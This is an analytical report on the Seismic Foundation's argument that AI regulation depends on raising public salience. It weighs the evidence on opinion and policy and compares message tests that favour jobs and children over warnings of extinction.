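# The Seismic Foundation's case for changing AI policy through mass public opinion

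## What the Seismic Foundation is and what it argues

The Seismic Foundation is a small non-profit that uses media and marketing to make the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) matter to the public. Its leaders come from advertising and journalism, not from AI research or government. They argue that lawmakers will not restrain AI companies until voters care enough to demand it. They also argue that worries about jobs and children will make voters care sooner than warnings that AI might end the human race will.

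Sander Volten founded the organisation and is its chief executive. He previously worked at the advertising agency 180, where, according to the Women's Forum's speaker biography *Sander Volten*, he had more than 300 colleagues across Amsterdam, Los Angeles, New York and Dubai. He has served on the board of Aflatoun International, which promotes financial education for young people. Philip Trippenbach, Seismic's strategy director, is a former journalist at the Canadian broadcaster CBC and at the BBC. He is the lead author of the paper that explains the foundation's reasoning most fully.

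Populer's *Seismic Foundation*, an entry in a third-party company directory, lists the foundation as founded in 2025, with two to ten staff and headquarters in Wilmington, Delaware. A directory entry is weak evidence for a founding date, but 2025 is consistent with the foundation's earliest known report, which is based on a survey from June 2025. The location is less certain, because Idealist's *Seismic Foundation*, a page on a non-profit jobs site, places the organisation in Washington, DC. The two sources may both be right, since many American organisations register in Delaware and work elsewhere.

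It is unclear who funds Seismic's work. Seismic named no funder in its 2025 press release or paper. An obvious candidate is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn supports many AI safety groups. In its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, the fund recommended about $34 million in grants, including some to other groups that speak to the public about AI, such as the Center for Humane Technology. Seismic is not in the published table, but the fund says the table covers only most of its recommendations, so the absence is weak evidence that it did not recommend a grant to Seismic.

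On its Idealist page, Seismic calls itself "a center of marketing excellence" that provides specialist marketing and communications skills. That sounds more like an agency working for a cause than a movement with members. The mission statement there is mild. Seismic wants the integration of AI into society to be "beneficial for everyone", and it uses media to create urgency and encourage action "among key decision-makers and their constituents". The version on Populer is a little more pointed, since it adds the word "safe" and a reference to mitigating AI's risks, but neither version mentions extinction.

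The foundation's known output is research rather than advertising. In July 2025 it announced *On the Razor's Edge*, a report on a survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. The report identified five groups that Seismic considered closest to taking civic action on AI. Volten compared public opinion to a forest with five "tinder-dry" places, where a round of layoffs or a scandal could start a fire. The announcement dealt with relationships, children, work and inequality, and did not reveal the foundation's interest in catastrophe.

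The second document, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, November 2025), tells people who already worry about AI destroying humanity to stop leading with that worry. Two of its four authors work at Seismic. The others come from Blue State, a campaigning and fundraising agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. The paper also reports a new experiment in which 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages about AI.

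Seismic was still active in 2026. In March it signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which favours keeping humans in charge of AI. More than forty organisations endorsed it, an unusual mix that included the technology institute of the AFL-CIO (the main American union federation), the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies, and groups such as ControlAI and Pause AI that campaign openly about the risk of human extinction from AI. In August Seismic was advertising for a programme lead for North America.

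### Basic terms

A theory of change is an organisation's account of how its activities should lead to the result it wants. Seismic's activity is communication and the result it wants is AI regulation, so most of its theory concerns the steps in between.

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Everyday harms, which Seismic calls "proximate harms", are AI's current or near-term effects on jobs, children, relationships and mental health. These harms are smaller in scale but more familiar, since most people know someone who has lost a job and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

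An elite-focused strategy tries to change AI policy by persuading officials, experts and company staff without first building public demand. Public campaigning uses media, advertising or organising to change what large numbers of people think or do about AI. Seismic's mission statement mentions decision-makers as well as their constituents, but the foundation expects officials to change their positions after their voters do.

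Salience is how high the public ranks an issue among the problems it thinks important. It differs from what people say when a pollster asks about that issue alone, and Seismic's approach depends on this difference. The foundation writes on Idealist that "awareness is one thing, raising cultural salience is another."

In various polls, around 60 per cent of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. Yet when Seismic asked people to rank problems by importance, they placed AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. An awareness campaign would try to raise the 60 per cent figure, while a salience campaign could succeed without changing it if people ranked AI higher among their concerns.

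Support for regulation can be just as wide and still give politicians little reason to act. In a February and March 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, 65 per cent of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents. A member of Congress could believe that figure and still do nothing, reasonably guessing that those same people will vote on prices or healthcare.

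### The argument in four premises

Trippenbach and colleagues do not number their premises, but their argument comes down to these four:

1. Lawmakers will not act against the AI industry unless AI is a salient issue.
2. Warnings of extinction have not made it salient.
3. Messages about everyday harms can make it salient, especially among receptive groups.
4. The resulting public demand can produce rules that also limit catastrophic risks.

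The first premise starts from the ordinary view that elected officials in a democracy respond to public support and demand, at least from the constituencies they need. When the public ranks an issue low, it is mostly decided by organised interests and the leanings of whoever holds office. The authors think that in the United States both favour the AI industry. They point to the technology lobby, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025, and new super PACs (political committees that can spend without limit on elections) set up to help elect legislators disinclined to regulate AI. The cryptocurrency industry had already used such methods successfully. On this view, public indifference itself affects policy, because it leaves companies that want to move faster unopposed.

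The Seismic Foundation states this premise in a stronger and a weaker form. The stronger form is that without salience "policymakers will not act against entrenched interests", which implies that an elite-focused strategy cannot succeed wherever the industry resists. The weaker form is only that officials become likely to act once AI has moved up the agenda, which makes the success of an elite-focused strategy improbable but still possible. The Foundation supports the premise with studies of earlier campaigns, including those for civil rights, climate policy and gun rights.

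The second premise is that warnings that AI could kill everyone have not produced a mass movement. Prominent scientists and executives have issued such warnings repeatedly since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The best known is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023, which drew worldwide coverage. Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the lack of a movement: people push away reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth and so find fast-moving AI scenarios unrealistic, and they engage poorly with dangers unlike anything they have experienced.

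The authors object to the choice of message but do not doubt the danger itself. They write that the existential risks hold up under logical analysis and that leading AI experts take them seriously. They include themselves among the people who were moved to act by early warnings of mortal danger, and they suggest that such people are unusual.

Nuclear war is an apparent counterexample to the second premise. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on the United States, affected both public opinion and policy, although its subject was a threat to civilisation that most viewers had never experienced. Trippenbach and colleagues answer that nuclear destruction was not remote in the way that an AI takeover is. Atomic bombs had already destroyed two cities, schoolchildren had seen the pictures, and millions of people still alive in 1983 remembered the bombing of Europe and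 Asia. The second premise therefore allows that an existential threat can move the public when people can connect it with something they or their parents lived through.

The third premise also rests on that connection with experience. People judge a danger more likely when examples come easily to mind, and they attend more closely to what affects their own lives. Seismic therefore recommends leading with jobs and employment and with children and relationships, the two strongest themes in its surveys and message test. It also thinks most people see AI as part of a larger set of pressures that make life less secure, rather than as a separate problem, a view it thinks is strongest among worse-off people, who tend to trust institutions less. On this account, campaigners do not have to create a new worry about AI, because people already worry about it in connection with their wages or their teenager's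 phone.

Like a marketing plan, Seismic's strategy focuses on the people closest to acting instead of trying to persuade everybody. It singles out two groups who are concerned about AI and tend to vote, sign petitions or protest. The "Tech-Positive Urbanites" are educated, heavy users of AI who fear for their own white-collar jobs. The "World Guardians" are somewhat older and more affluent. They feel fairly safe at work and worry more about society and future generations. The foundation estimates the two groups at roughly 20 million and 31 million people across the five countries.

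The fourth premise has to link everyday harms back to catastrophe, and it depends on two ideas. The first is "policy demand", Seismic's term for pressure on lawmakers from many groups with different worries about AI. A parent, a union and a mental health charity may agree on little else, but each gives a legislator a reason to act on AI. Seismic compares this with the way air quality, biodiversity and energy security came together under the heading of "the environment", though it offers the comparison as an aid to thinking and not as a prediction. The organisations behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* look much like the coalition Seismic had in mind, although signing the same declaration does not mean they will press legislators together.

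The second idea is spillover, the hope that rules passed because of everyday harms will also reduce catastrophic risks. The foundation's example is the public reaction to cases in which teenagers killed themselves after long exchanges with chatbots. To prevent more such deaths, a legislature might require companies to test their systems before release, submit to independent audits, accept legal liability for harm, disclose more about their products and protect whistleblowers. None of these measures is specific to chatbots or children. A regulator with the power and staff to check a system for one kind of danger could, in principle, check it for another.

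Together, the four premises support the recommendation that anyone who wants to limit catastrophic risk from AI should campaign on everyday harms if nothing else will make the issue salient. Trippenbach and colleagues go further and call mobilisation around everyday harms "not sufficient in itself" but "necessary". That stronger claim depends on the assumption that nothing else could make the issue salient, which is not among the premises. A large accident involving AI, for instance, might make the issue more important to the public without any campaign.

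The paper is more cautious about the last step in its body than in its abstract. The abstract concludes that the strategy "creates the conditions for successful regulatory change", and the same sentence appears in the executive summary of *From catastrophic to concrete*, the Centre for Future Generations' web page presenting the paper. The body calls spillover plausible but contingent. Public anger over chatbots could end in age restrictions or parental controls, which would calm parents and leave the government no better able to oversee the most powerful systems. It could also provoke the industry into portraying the whole subject as a moral panic. The paper recommends that campaigners try to avoid the first outcome by treating each early law as a step towards broader regulation and continuing to press after it passes.

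## Why public concern is supposed to move lawmakers and companies

Most Americans favour more AI regulation when a pollster asks about it, but very few raise the subject unprompted. Gallup regularly asks people to name the country's most important problem in their own words. An AI safety advocate who reviewed the polls in July 2026 put AI's share of the answers at about 1 per cent, though it was rising fast. That figure predates the November elections, so the current share may be higher. Pew's February 2025 ranking of 24 national problems did not include AI.

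Seismic's first premise is that politicians respond to salience more than to support. To see why they might, suppose a district has 300,000 voters, 1 per cent of them choose a candidate on AI policy, and that 1 per cent splits 70 to 30 in favour of regulation. A candidate who supports regulation gains 2,100 votes and loses 900, for a net gain of 1,200. A hostile advertising campaign could easily lose the candidate more votes than that. If 5 per cent voted on AI, the net gain would be 6,000, even though nobody had changed their mind about regulation. Shifting the original 1 per cent to an 80 to 20 split would raise the net gain to only 1,800.

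The example also shows that Trippenbach and colleagues skip the step from worrying about AI to voting on it. Someone can think AI is among the country's worst problems and still vote for their usual party.

### What the political science supports

The strongest support among the works the paper cites is a 2003 review by the sociologist Paul Burstein, who coded the results of published studies on opinion and policy. He found that public opinion had a substantial effect on policy, and that the effect was larger on issues the public considered more important. The effect remained strong after accounting for the influence of political organisations and elites. He also cautioned against generalising far beyond the cases studied.

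Jason Barabas found in 2016 that studies starting from survey questions and then looking for policy changes find different patterns from studies starting from the legislative agenda and then looking for surveys. Often no survey has asked about the concrete options before Congress. Trippenbach and colleagues cite Barabas for the claim that elites and institutions decide issues the public pays little attention to. That claim may well be right, but it does not follow from his finding, which is about how the choice of issues affects a study's results.

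Public concern about an issue is more clearly linked to what politicians discuss than to what they enact. *Who Leads?*, a study of agenda-setting by legislators and the public, summarises earlier work on the economy, health, the environment and foreign trade. That work found that Congress devoted a larger share of its hearings to one of these issues when more Americans named it as the most important problem. But a committee can hold hearings for years without producing a law.

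The paper's best example of outsiders raising an issue's salience is the civil rights movement. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Wasow studied Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972 and found that nonviolent ones drove news coverage, speeches in Congress and public opinion, particularly when police or vigilantes attacked the protesters. The share of Americans naming civil rights as the most important problem rose from about 5 per cent in December 1962 to 48 per cent in mid-1963. Counties near nonviolent protests also moved 1.6 to 2.5 per cent towards Democratic presidential candidates.

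This is good evidence that people with little power can change the agenda, but it comes from disruptive protest, not media campaigns. The 1963 peak also faded almost as fast as it came, which suggests that campaigners may have only months to turn attention into a bill. Attention can also backfire. Violence by protesters moved public concern towards "social control", and Wasow estimates that it shifted enough white voters towards the Republicans in 1968 to decide the election.

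*The Day After* is closer to what Seismic does. In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the film and again afterwards. Nuclear war became more salient, and people were more likely to say they would take part in anti-nuclear activity, but the film did little to change views on a nuclear freeze. This fits Seismic's distinction between salience and opinion rather well. Many of the effects appeared even among people who had not watched, probably because of the publicity around the film. But respondents also felt less able to make a difference, and because the study measured attitudes and intentions, it cannot support the paper's statement that the film affected policy.

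Trippenbach and colleagues also cite the political scientist Matt Grossmann, who found that historians credited nearly 300 interest groups with at least one American policy change since 1945. Grossmann's own account, *What it takes to be a major player in policymaking* (Sunlight Foundation, 2014), is less encouraging for a small newcomer. Fewer than 10 per cent of those groups were credited with three or more changes, and the best predictors of a group's prominence were its age and the size of its in-house political staff. The count leaves out every group that tried and failed, so it gives no success rate.

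Grossmann calls the direct role of public opinion "comparatively muted" in a companion article, the Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014). Historians credited advocacy groups more often than business overall, but they credited business more often in some fields, including technology. His evidence therefore supports Seismic's hope of a coalition more than its emphasis on the general public. The AFL-CIO, whose technology institute endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, is among the groups historians credited most often.

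The best-known evidence against the premise is a 2014 study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They compared public support for 1,779 proposed policies, taken from surveys between 1981 and 2002, with whether the government adopted each one within four years. They concluded that affluent Americans and business groups had substantial independent influence and that average citizens had little or none. Pollsters tend to ask about prominent issues, so the data lean towards cases where public opinion should have counted most. This weakens one reply Seismic could make, that public support should be expected to fail when people don't see the issue as a priority.

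A more damaging reply came in May 2026, when *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns 2026) reanalysed the same data. The views of affluent and middle-income Americans in the data are so closely correlated (0.94) that it is very hard to separate their influence. Gilens had tried to separate it by looking only at policies on which two income groups differed by more than 10 percentage points.

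Enns shows that this choice can hide the influence of poorer people. Policies that the rich supported more than the poor did passed more often overall, and they tend to have low support among the poor. Policies that the poor supported more passed less often and tend to have high support among the poor. Within each group, policies with more support among the poor can be more likely to pass, but this relationship can disappear when researchers combine the groups. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Gilens and Page's 2014 method avoids the problem but depends heavily on an estimate of measurement error that nobody can check.

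Enns then treated the public as a single group. With all variables on a scale from 0 to 1, the coefficient for public opinion was 3.11, compared with 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups. The difference between the public and business groups was not statistically reliable. The coefficients show only associations, and Enns acknowledges that the model may not be correct. The data also don't measure what billionaires want, which is a serious omission for AI, where a few very rich donors fund much of the political spending.

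The evidence favours Seismic's weaker claim, that salience makes lawmakers more likely to act. It gives little support to the stronger claim that they will not act against the industry without it. If public opinion already predicts policy about as well as business opinion does, low salience makes action harder but does not prevent it.

### The route to AI companies

Seismic's paper describes AI companies as lobbyists who resist regulation and as the organisations it would bind, but doesn't separately explain how public concern would change their behaviour. Public concern would therefore affect companies through government. New rules would discourage them from releasing unsafe systems. Mandatory testing can delay a release, audits make bad results harder to hide, and liability makes the company pay for harm. Whistleblower protection gives regulators a source of information inside the company.

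Public anger could also affect companies through their customers, staff or reputation. The paper comes closest to this argument when it reports that 42 per cent of respondents doubted that AI developers have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33 per cent believed they do. It treats this distrust as a sign that people are ready for political action and does not suggest a boycott.

Even a campaign aimed at the industry may work through politicians. The group QuitGPT sponsors an Action Network petition, *No AI money in politics*, urging politicians to refuse money from Leading the Future, the industry's largest super PAC network. The petition's complaints range from bosses who impose AI on their workers to data centres in rural communities, much like the mix of worries that Seismic hopes to bring together. Employees may have more direct leverage than customers, since they can object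 internally or resign in public. But persuading a few thousand researchers is an elite-focused strategy that does not need a mass audience.

### The case for going straight to officials

Direct persuasion has advantages that a media campaign cannot match. An expert can brief a minister's adviser within days of a new development, focus on one clause of a bill, and suggest another the next morning if that clause proves unworkable. A public demand that has taken years to build is much harder to revise, which matters because a sensible request in AI policy can go out of date in months.

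*The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, a 2025 forum post, argues that researchers and American officials have already made up their minds about AI risk, so campaigners worried about extinction should turn to the general public. According to the post, persuasion works best on people who know little about a subject, and the first attempt is the most effective. One commenter replied that machine learning researchers update their views on AI risk all the time.

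The post's reasoning could also support persuading officials directly, because many have yet to hear the argument. The advocate who reviewed the salience polls runs a think tank that briefs European and international officials. This advocate estimates that most policymakers have never had a serious conversation about the danger, and that success depends on a large share of the 100 to 1,000 most influential people understanding it. The estimates are rough and come from someone whose organisation does this work. A separate count from 2025 makes them more plausible, since it found only about 56 full-time equivalent advocates in American AI governance, compared with about 203 researchers.

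There are signs that direct persuasion can work while AI is a low priority for voters. By mid-2026, about 40 members of Congress had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most things people can), up from a handful in early 2023. In Canada, one ControlAI campaigner assembled a cross-party group of MPs and prompted parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. Neither result is a law, and it is still unclear whether officials who understand the danger will take on the industry when their voters are not asking them to.

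The two strategies complement each other because public concern gives officials a reason to spend time and political capital on AI, while experts supply the text of a rule that would work. Historians most often credited the interest groups Grossmann studied for advocacy or endorsements, which included developing ideas and writing legislation. If salience rises and falls as quickly as it did in 1963, someone needs to have a draft ready beforehand. The think-tank head similarly argues that crises lead to regulation only if officials already understand what they are seeing. The same advocate also praises Seismic's survey as nearly the only systematic research on how to win people over.

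### Three recent tests

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Much of the industry had wanted the moratorium. It lost even though AI lacked the salience that Seismic considers necessary, having ranked low among public concerns in Seismic's survey a month earlier. Republican governors and state attorneys general from both parties had opposed the measure, which would have taken power away from the states. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who led the effort to remove it, warned that it could let technology companies exploit children. Her argument fits Seismic's advice on messaging, but it does not show that pressure from voters decided the vote.

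Seismic can fairly argue that blocking a proposal is easier than passing one. Grossmann notes that the interest groups in Gilens and Page's data succeeded 74 per cent of the time when they opposed a change and only slightly more than half the time when they wanted one. The industry was the side asking for change on the moratorium, but its critics would be the ones asking for change if they sought a bill to impose testing or liability.

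The 2026 elections offer better evidence of public pressure, though its effect is hard to separate from other causes. Super PACs backed by OpenAI and the venture capital firm a16z set out to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers behind them, according to Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026). Their most prominent target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state AI bill and was running for Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), citing an analysis by The Intercept, puts spending for and against Bores at $21.3 million. That was over two-fifths of all primary spending by Leading the Future and Public First, a rival network critical of the industry's campaign against regulation. Bores lost in June, but said the spending had helped "elevate the issue of AI".

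*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that by October the industry's groups had changed tactics and become more cautious in the face of a bipartisan backlash. Only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. This is probably the clearest sign in the campaign that public hostility influenced the industry, although spending on safe seats is also a cheap way to win allies in Congress.

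White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning. They had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Much of that money probably came from cryptocurrency groups, because AI groups had put little into contested races by late October. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that the AI groups' largest general-election bet failed and most of the Republicans they backed lost. But Democrats won control of Congress that night, so many of those Republicans might have lost anyway.

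Data centres are the AI issue most likely to have moved votes. Chow (2026) concludes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to them helped to shape key races. If that is right, it supports Seismic's general claim that people act on what affects them directly. It reflects less well on the foundation's research, which did not include data centres among the six themes in its message test. A new member of Congress also cannot infer from votes against a local data centre that voters want safety testing.

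On 29 September 2026, five weeks before the elections, AI companies signed a White House accord with President Trump that contained voluntary commitments. The accord came closer to what Seismic wants, without a new law. On 3 December the White House said that six of the companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Seismic hopes public demand will bring about independent auditing, among other measures.

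Public pressure may have contributed to the accord, since an administration facing elections had reason to look active on AI. But the companies may have hoped to avoid stricter legislation, or officials may have become worried about the technology themselves. The timing fits all three explanations, so better evidence would be testimony from the negotiators or proof that the White House was watching polls on AI when it drew up the terms.

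## Why it leads with jobs and children instead of extinction

Even if politicians act on whatever voters rank highly, campaigners still have to decide which worry about AI to raise, and most of Seismic's original research is about this choice. There is fairly good evidence that extinction is a weak opening message for the general public. There is less evidence for putting jobs first, and Seismic's explanation of why extinction does badly is mostly guesswork.

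### Three reasons extinction warnings might fail

Trippenbach and colleagues first draw on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people anxious, and that people protect themselves by dismissing the reminder or clinging to what they already believe. A slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", the title of a 2025 book about superintelligence, might therefore catch people's attention and then put them off. But the story they consider most powerful, a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, is also about death. They think it works because parents imagine losing their own child, which weakens the possible reply that a stranger's death is less threatening than one's own.

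The next barrier is that people underestimate exponential growth. An AI ability that starts at 1 and doubles every six months reaches 1,024 after five years, but someone who saw it go from 1 to 2 and expected it to keep adding 1 every six months would predict 11. To that person, a scenario like *AI 2027*, in which AI systems speed up AI research until they far surpass humans, feels unrealistic. Psychologists have found this bias even in educated people who know about it. This bias should also weaken warnings of mass unemployment, though, since those usually assume rapid progress too.

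The last barrier is a lack of personal reference points. People remember information better when they can relate it to themselves, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Films like *The Terminator* supply images, but the authors think they make the danger look like fantasy. If this is right, it explains why stories about children and jobs reach people when warnings about extinction do not, which the other two barriers don't explain well. However, the underlying experiments are about memory, and people remember many things they never act on.

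Seismic acknowledges that it has no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms operate for AI and is only inferring that they do. At least one experiment suggests otherwise. Compared with a control group, people shown frightening appeals about catastrophic AI risk rated the danger higher and supported regulation more. They were also more likely to look for further information, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear makes people avoid the subject. Hopeful appeals increased support for regulation the most.

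The paper's behavioural evidence is Google search data from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety published its statement, but from a very low base. The international AI summit at Bletchley Park that November barely affected them. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much higher, with peaks after news of three deaths: a Belgian man in April 2023, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III in October 2024 and 16-year-old Adam Raine in August 2025. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until the news about Raine, when they rose too.

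Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that suicide stories create interest in regulation and extinction warnings do not. The conclusion rests on a single episode, because searches for regulation stayed as flat after the first two suicide stories as they had after the extinction warnings. That episode was in late August 2025, when the industry's super PAC, Leading the Future, was also in the news. Google Trends also scales searches to the highest point on the chart, so one very large spike makes smaller rises look flat. Trippenbach and colleagues call the data "illustrative but limited".

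They answer the counterexample of nuclear war by saying that people in 1983 still remembered bombed cities, and that people with such memories built the non-proliferation movement of the 1950s and 1960s. But the fear seems to have lasted longer than the memories. When Rethink Priorities (2024) asked British adults, without prompting, to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century, 42 per cent named nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction. Climate change came first at 58 per cent, and only 9 per cent named AI. Few of those respondents can have remembered the Second World War, so decades of news and campaigning may be able to give people reference points they lack from experience.

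### What worried people in 2025

In Seismic's June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each country, 60 per cent were concerned about AI replacing human relationships and 57 per cent about its effect on jobs. Among parents, 52 per cent would worry if their child became friends with an AI, and 69 per cent if the child formed a romantic relationship with one (67 per cent in the Seismic Foundation's press release). Sixty per cent of students feared they would struggle to find work. Only 31 per cent of all respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity.

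These figures show that many people worry about everyday harms, but not that they worry any less about catastrophe. Concern about losing control of AI is just as common, at around 60 per cent.

A 2026 forum post claims instead that Seismic found concern about loss of control had fallen from 67 to 36 per cent in two years. The post probably misstates what Seismic measured. One survey in June 2025 cannot show a two-year fall, so the comparison must involve an older survey, which may have asked a different question. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the June 2025 survey as one of the polls where concern held steady at around 60 per cent. Their figure is safer to use, although they acknowledge that polls on AI harms in general were mixed.

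Opinion has since become more negative. In 2026, 47 per cent of Americans under 30 told Gallup that AI does more harm than good, up from 27 per cent in 2024. In a multi-country poll described by GZERO Media (2026), loss of human control was among the most common fears, alongside job losses and misuse. The danger may no longer seem as remote to ordinary people as Seismic's third barrier implies.

People also worry about jobs in Sweden, despite its strong unions and active labour market policy. Futurion's *AI väntas förvärra nästan allt* ("AI is expected to make almost everything worse", 2026) reports a survey of 2,013 Swedes conducted with Seismic in March 2026. Respondents were most pessimistic about AI's effect on disinformation and unemployment. Women were more pessimistic than men on nearly every subject, but the two groups were equally pessimistic about unemployment. In both, the share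 expecting AI to make unemployment worse within five years was about 30 percentage points larger than the share expecting AI to improve it.

### The people Seismic wants to reach

To find its audience, Seismic asked respondents to place themselves between two opposed statements on each of fifteen questions. Its analysts used principal component analysis to combine correlated answers into a smaller set of indices, then ran a clustering algorithm that sorted people into twenty groups. They picked out five groups that had a habit of civic action and were either concerned about AI or worked in jobs exposed to it. These were the Tech-Positive Urbanites, the World Guardians, the Anxious Alarmists, the Diverse Dreamers and the Stressed Strivers.

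The Tech-Positive Urbanites trust AI more than most people do, even to manage their money or mentor their children. But they are twice as likely as the average respondent to say AI could soon do almost everything in their job. In focus groups, some linked this to a wider loss of control, and one complained that rich people in technology "just see dollar signs". These worries make them an obvious audience for a campaign about work.

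The strategy suits the World Guardians, the larger of the two groups, less well. Fifty-seven per cent of them worry about AI making decisions in war and 54 per cent about its role in politics, compared with 49 per cent who worry about it replacing relationships. They are nearly twice as likely as average to fear that AI will make life harder for future generations, and 60 per cent think there is too little regulation, the highest share of any segment. They might well listen to a warning about catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss how their test messages performed by age, sex, parenthood and vote, but not by target group.

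It is also unclear how many of these people would act on AI, since someone who regularly marches about the climate may not have time for another cause.

### The message test

On 20 and 21 October 2025, the researchers showed 1,063 Americans short messages about AI and asked which would make them most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The 18 messages covered six themes, with three messages on each: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. This method, called maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff, stops people from rating everything highly.

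The test displayed messages 1,063 × 15 × 4 = 63,780 times in total, so each message appeared about 3,540 times. The simplest way to score a message is to subtract its "least" picks from its "most" picks and divide by its appearances. A message with 1,200 "most" picks and 600 "least" picks would score 600 / 3,540, or about 0.17. A score near zero means that people picked the message as "most" and "least" about equally often.

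Jobs came first and children second. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. The abstract overstates this last result by calling existential risk the worst theme "across all demographics". It ranked worst or second-worst for most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

With so many displays, random sampling error on each score should be only a few hundredths. The wording of individual messages is a bigger problem. One mental health message, in the voice of someone whose AI therapist had made them doubt what was real, scored so badly that it lowered the average for the whole theme, which was about zero without it. Extinction might also have scored better with three other messages, although in the study theme generally mattered more than style.

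The method also measures messages only against each other. Every question produces one "most" pick and one "least" pick, so the scores must average about zero across all 18 messages. Even if every message had made people want to call their representative, one theme would still have come last. To learn whether the extinction messages work at all, the researchers would have needed a control group that saw no message or an unrelated one. They also recorded only what respondents predicted they would do, and people tend to predict their own behaviour badly.

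Although jobs was the winning theme, children look like a safer choice. Participants in Seismic's focus groups cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, because they often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. The messages about children had the most consistent scores of any theme, and people without children ranked them second.

The third-placed theme, a weapon of mass destruction built with AI's help, is a catastrophic risk rather than an everyday harm, yet it beat inequality and mental health. It appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, and the authors suspect that current security worries raised its score. Still, the result suggests that people can respond to a catastrophe when they can picture how it would happen.

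### A larger trial in Britain

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a stronger test in 2026. Its funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support, described a "mobilization gap" between the many people who worry about AI and the few who act. The resulting trial covered eleven harms and had 3,467 British participants. The researchers registered their plan in advance, randomly assigned what people read, and then measured participants' willingness to act. More than a quarter of participants then signed a real petition for AI regulation.

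Extinction came last again, scoring 14 on an index where the top harm scored 100. The index compares harms with each other and does not measure the percentage of readers willing to act. Two teams using different methods in different countries have now ranked extinction last, which is Seismic's best support for its second premise.

The trial gives less support to the third premise. Environmental damage, which Seismic had not tested, came first. Job loss was the harm people most often raised on their own, but it scored only 58.

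| Worry | Share concerned when asked | Seismic's message test | Social Change Lab's trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 57% | 1st of 6 | 58 |
| Relationships | 60% | no separate theme | 38 |
| Children | 69% of parents (AI romance) | 2nd of 6 | no separate harm |
| Extinction or loss of control | about 60% (loss of control) | 6th of 6 | 14 |
| Environment | no figure | not tested | 100 |

The results on jobs may differ because Americans depend more than Britons on their employers for things like health insurance. They may also differ because Seismic's test asked people to compare messages side by side, while the British trial had them read about a harm and then say what they would do. What people say they would do is closer to what a campaign needs to know, so the British trial deserves more weight.

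In the British trial, anger, a sense that the harm was happening now, and concern for other people all predicted willingness to act, but anxiety did not. These results fit Seismic's advice about children better than its advice about jobs. Reading about AI in warfare also raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. Campaigners who want the public to take extinction seriously may do better to describe a way it could happen than to say only that it could.

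### The case for talking about extinction anyway

Some groups are trying the opposite approach. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an event in Berkeley, California, where people who usually make videos about romance novels or technology tips got advice on how to tell their followers that rogue AI could wipe out humanity.

The simplest argument for leading with extinction is honesty. Seismic doesn't need to say anything false about jobs or children, and it has published its reasoning. But a parent who signs a petition about chatbots may feel used on learning that the organisers were mainly worried about extinction, and industry lobbyists would readily point this out.

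Being candid about extinction also makes it easier to ask for measures that match the danger. People who think the most powerful AI systems could kill everyone have an obvious reason to support limits on training them. Fear for a teenager's mental health is a good reason to want age checks but gives people little reason to want those limits, so Seismic has to rely on that fear spilling over into support for training limits.

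A movement also doesn't need a message that appeals to the average person. One per cent of American adults is more than 2.5 million people, and a message that most of the public finds unconvincing could still persuade that 1 per cent to give up their weekends. Average scores would not reveal this. Such a message persuaded Seismic's own authors. So far, though, protests have been small. Pause AI's biggest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people.

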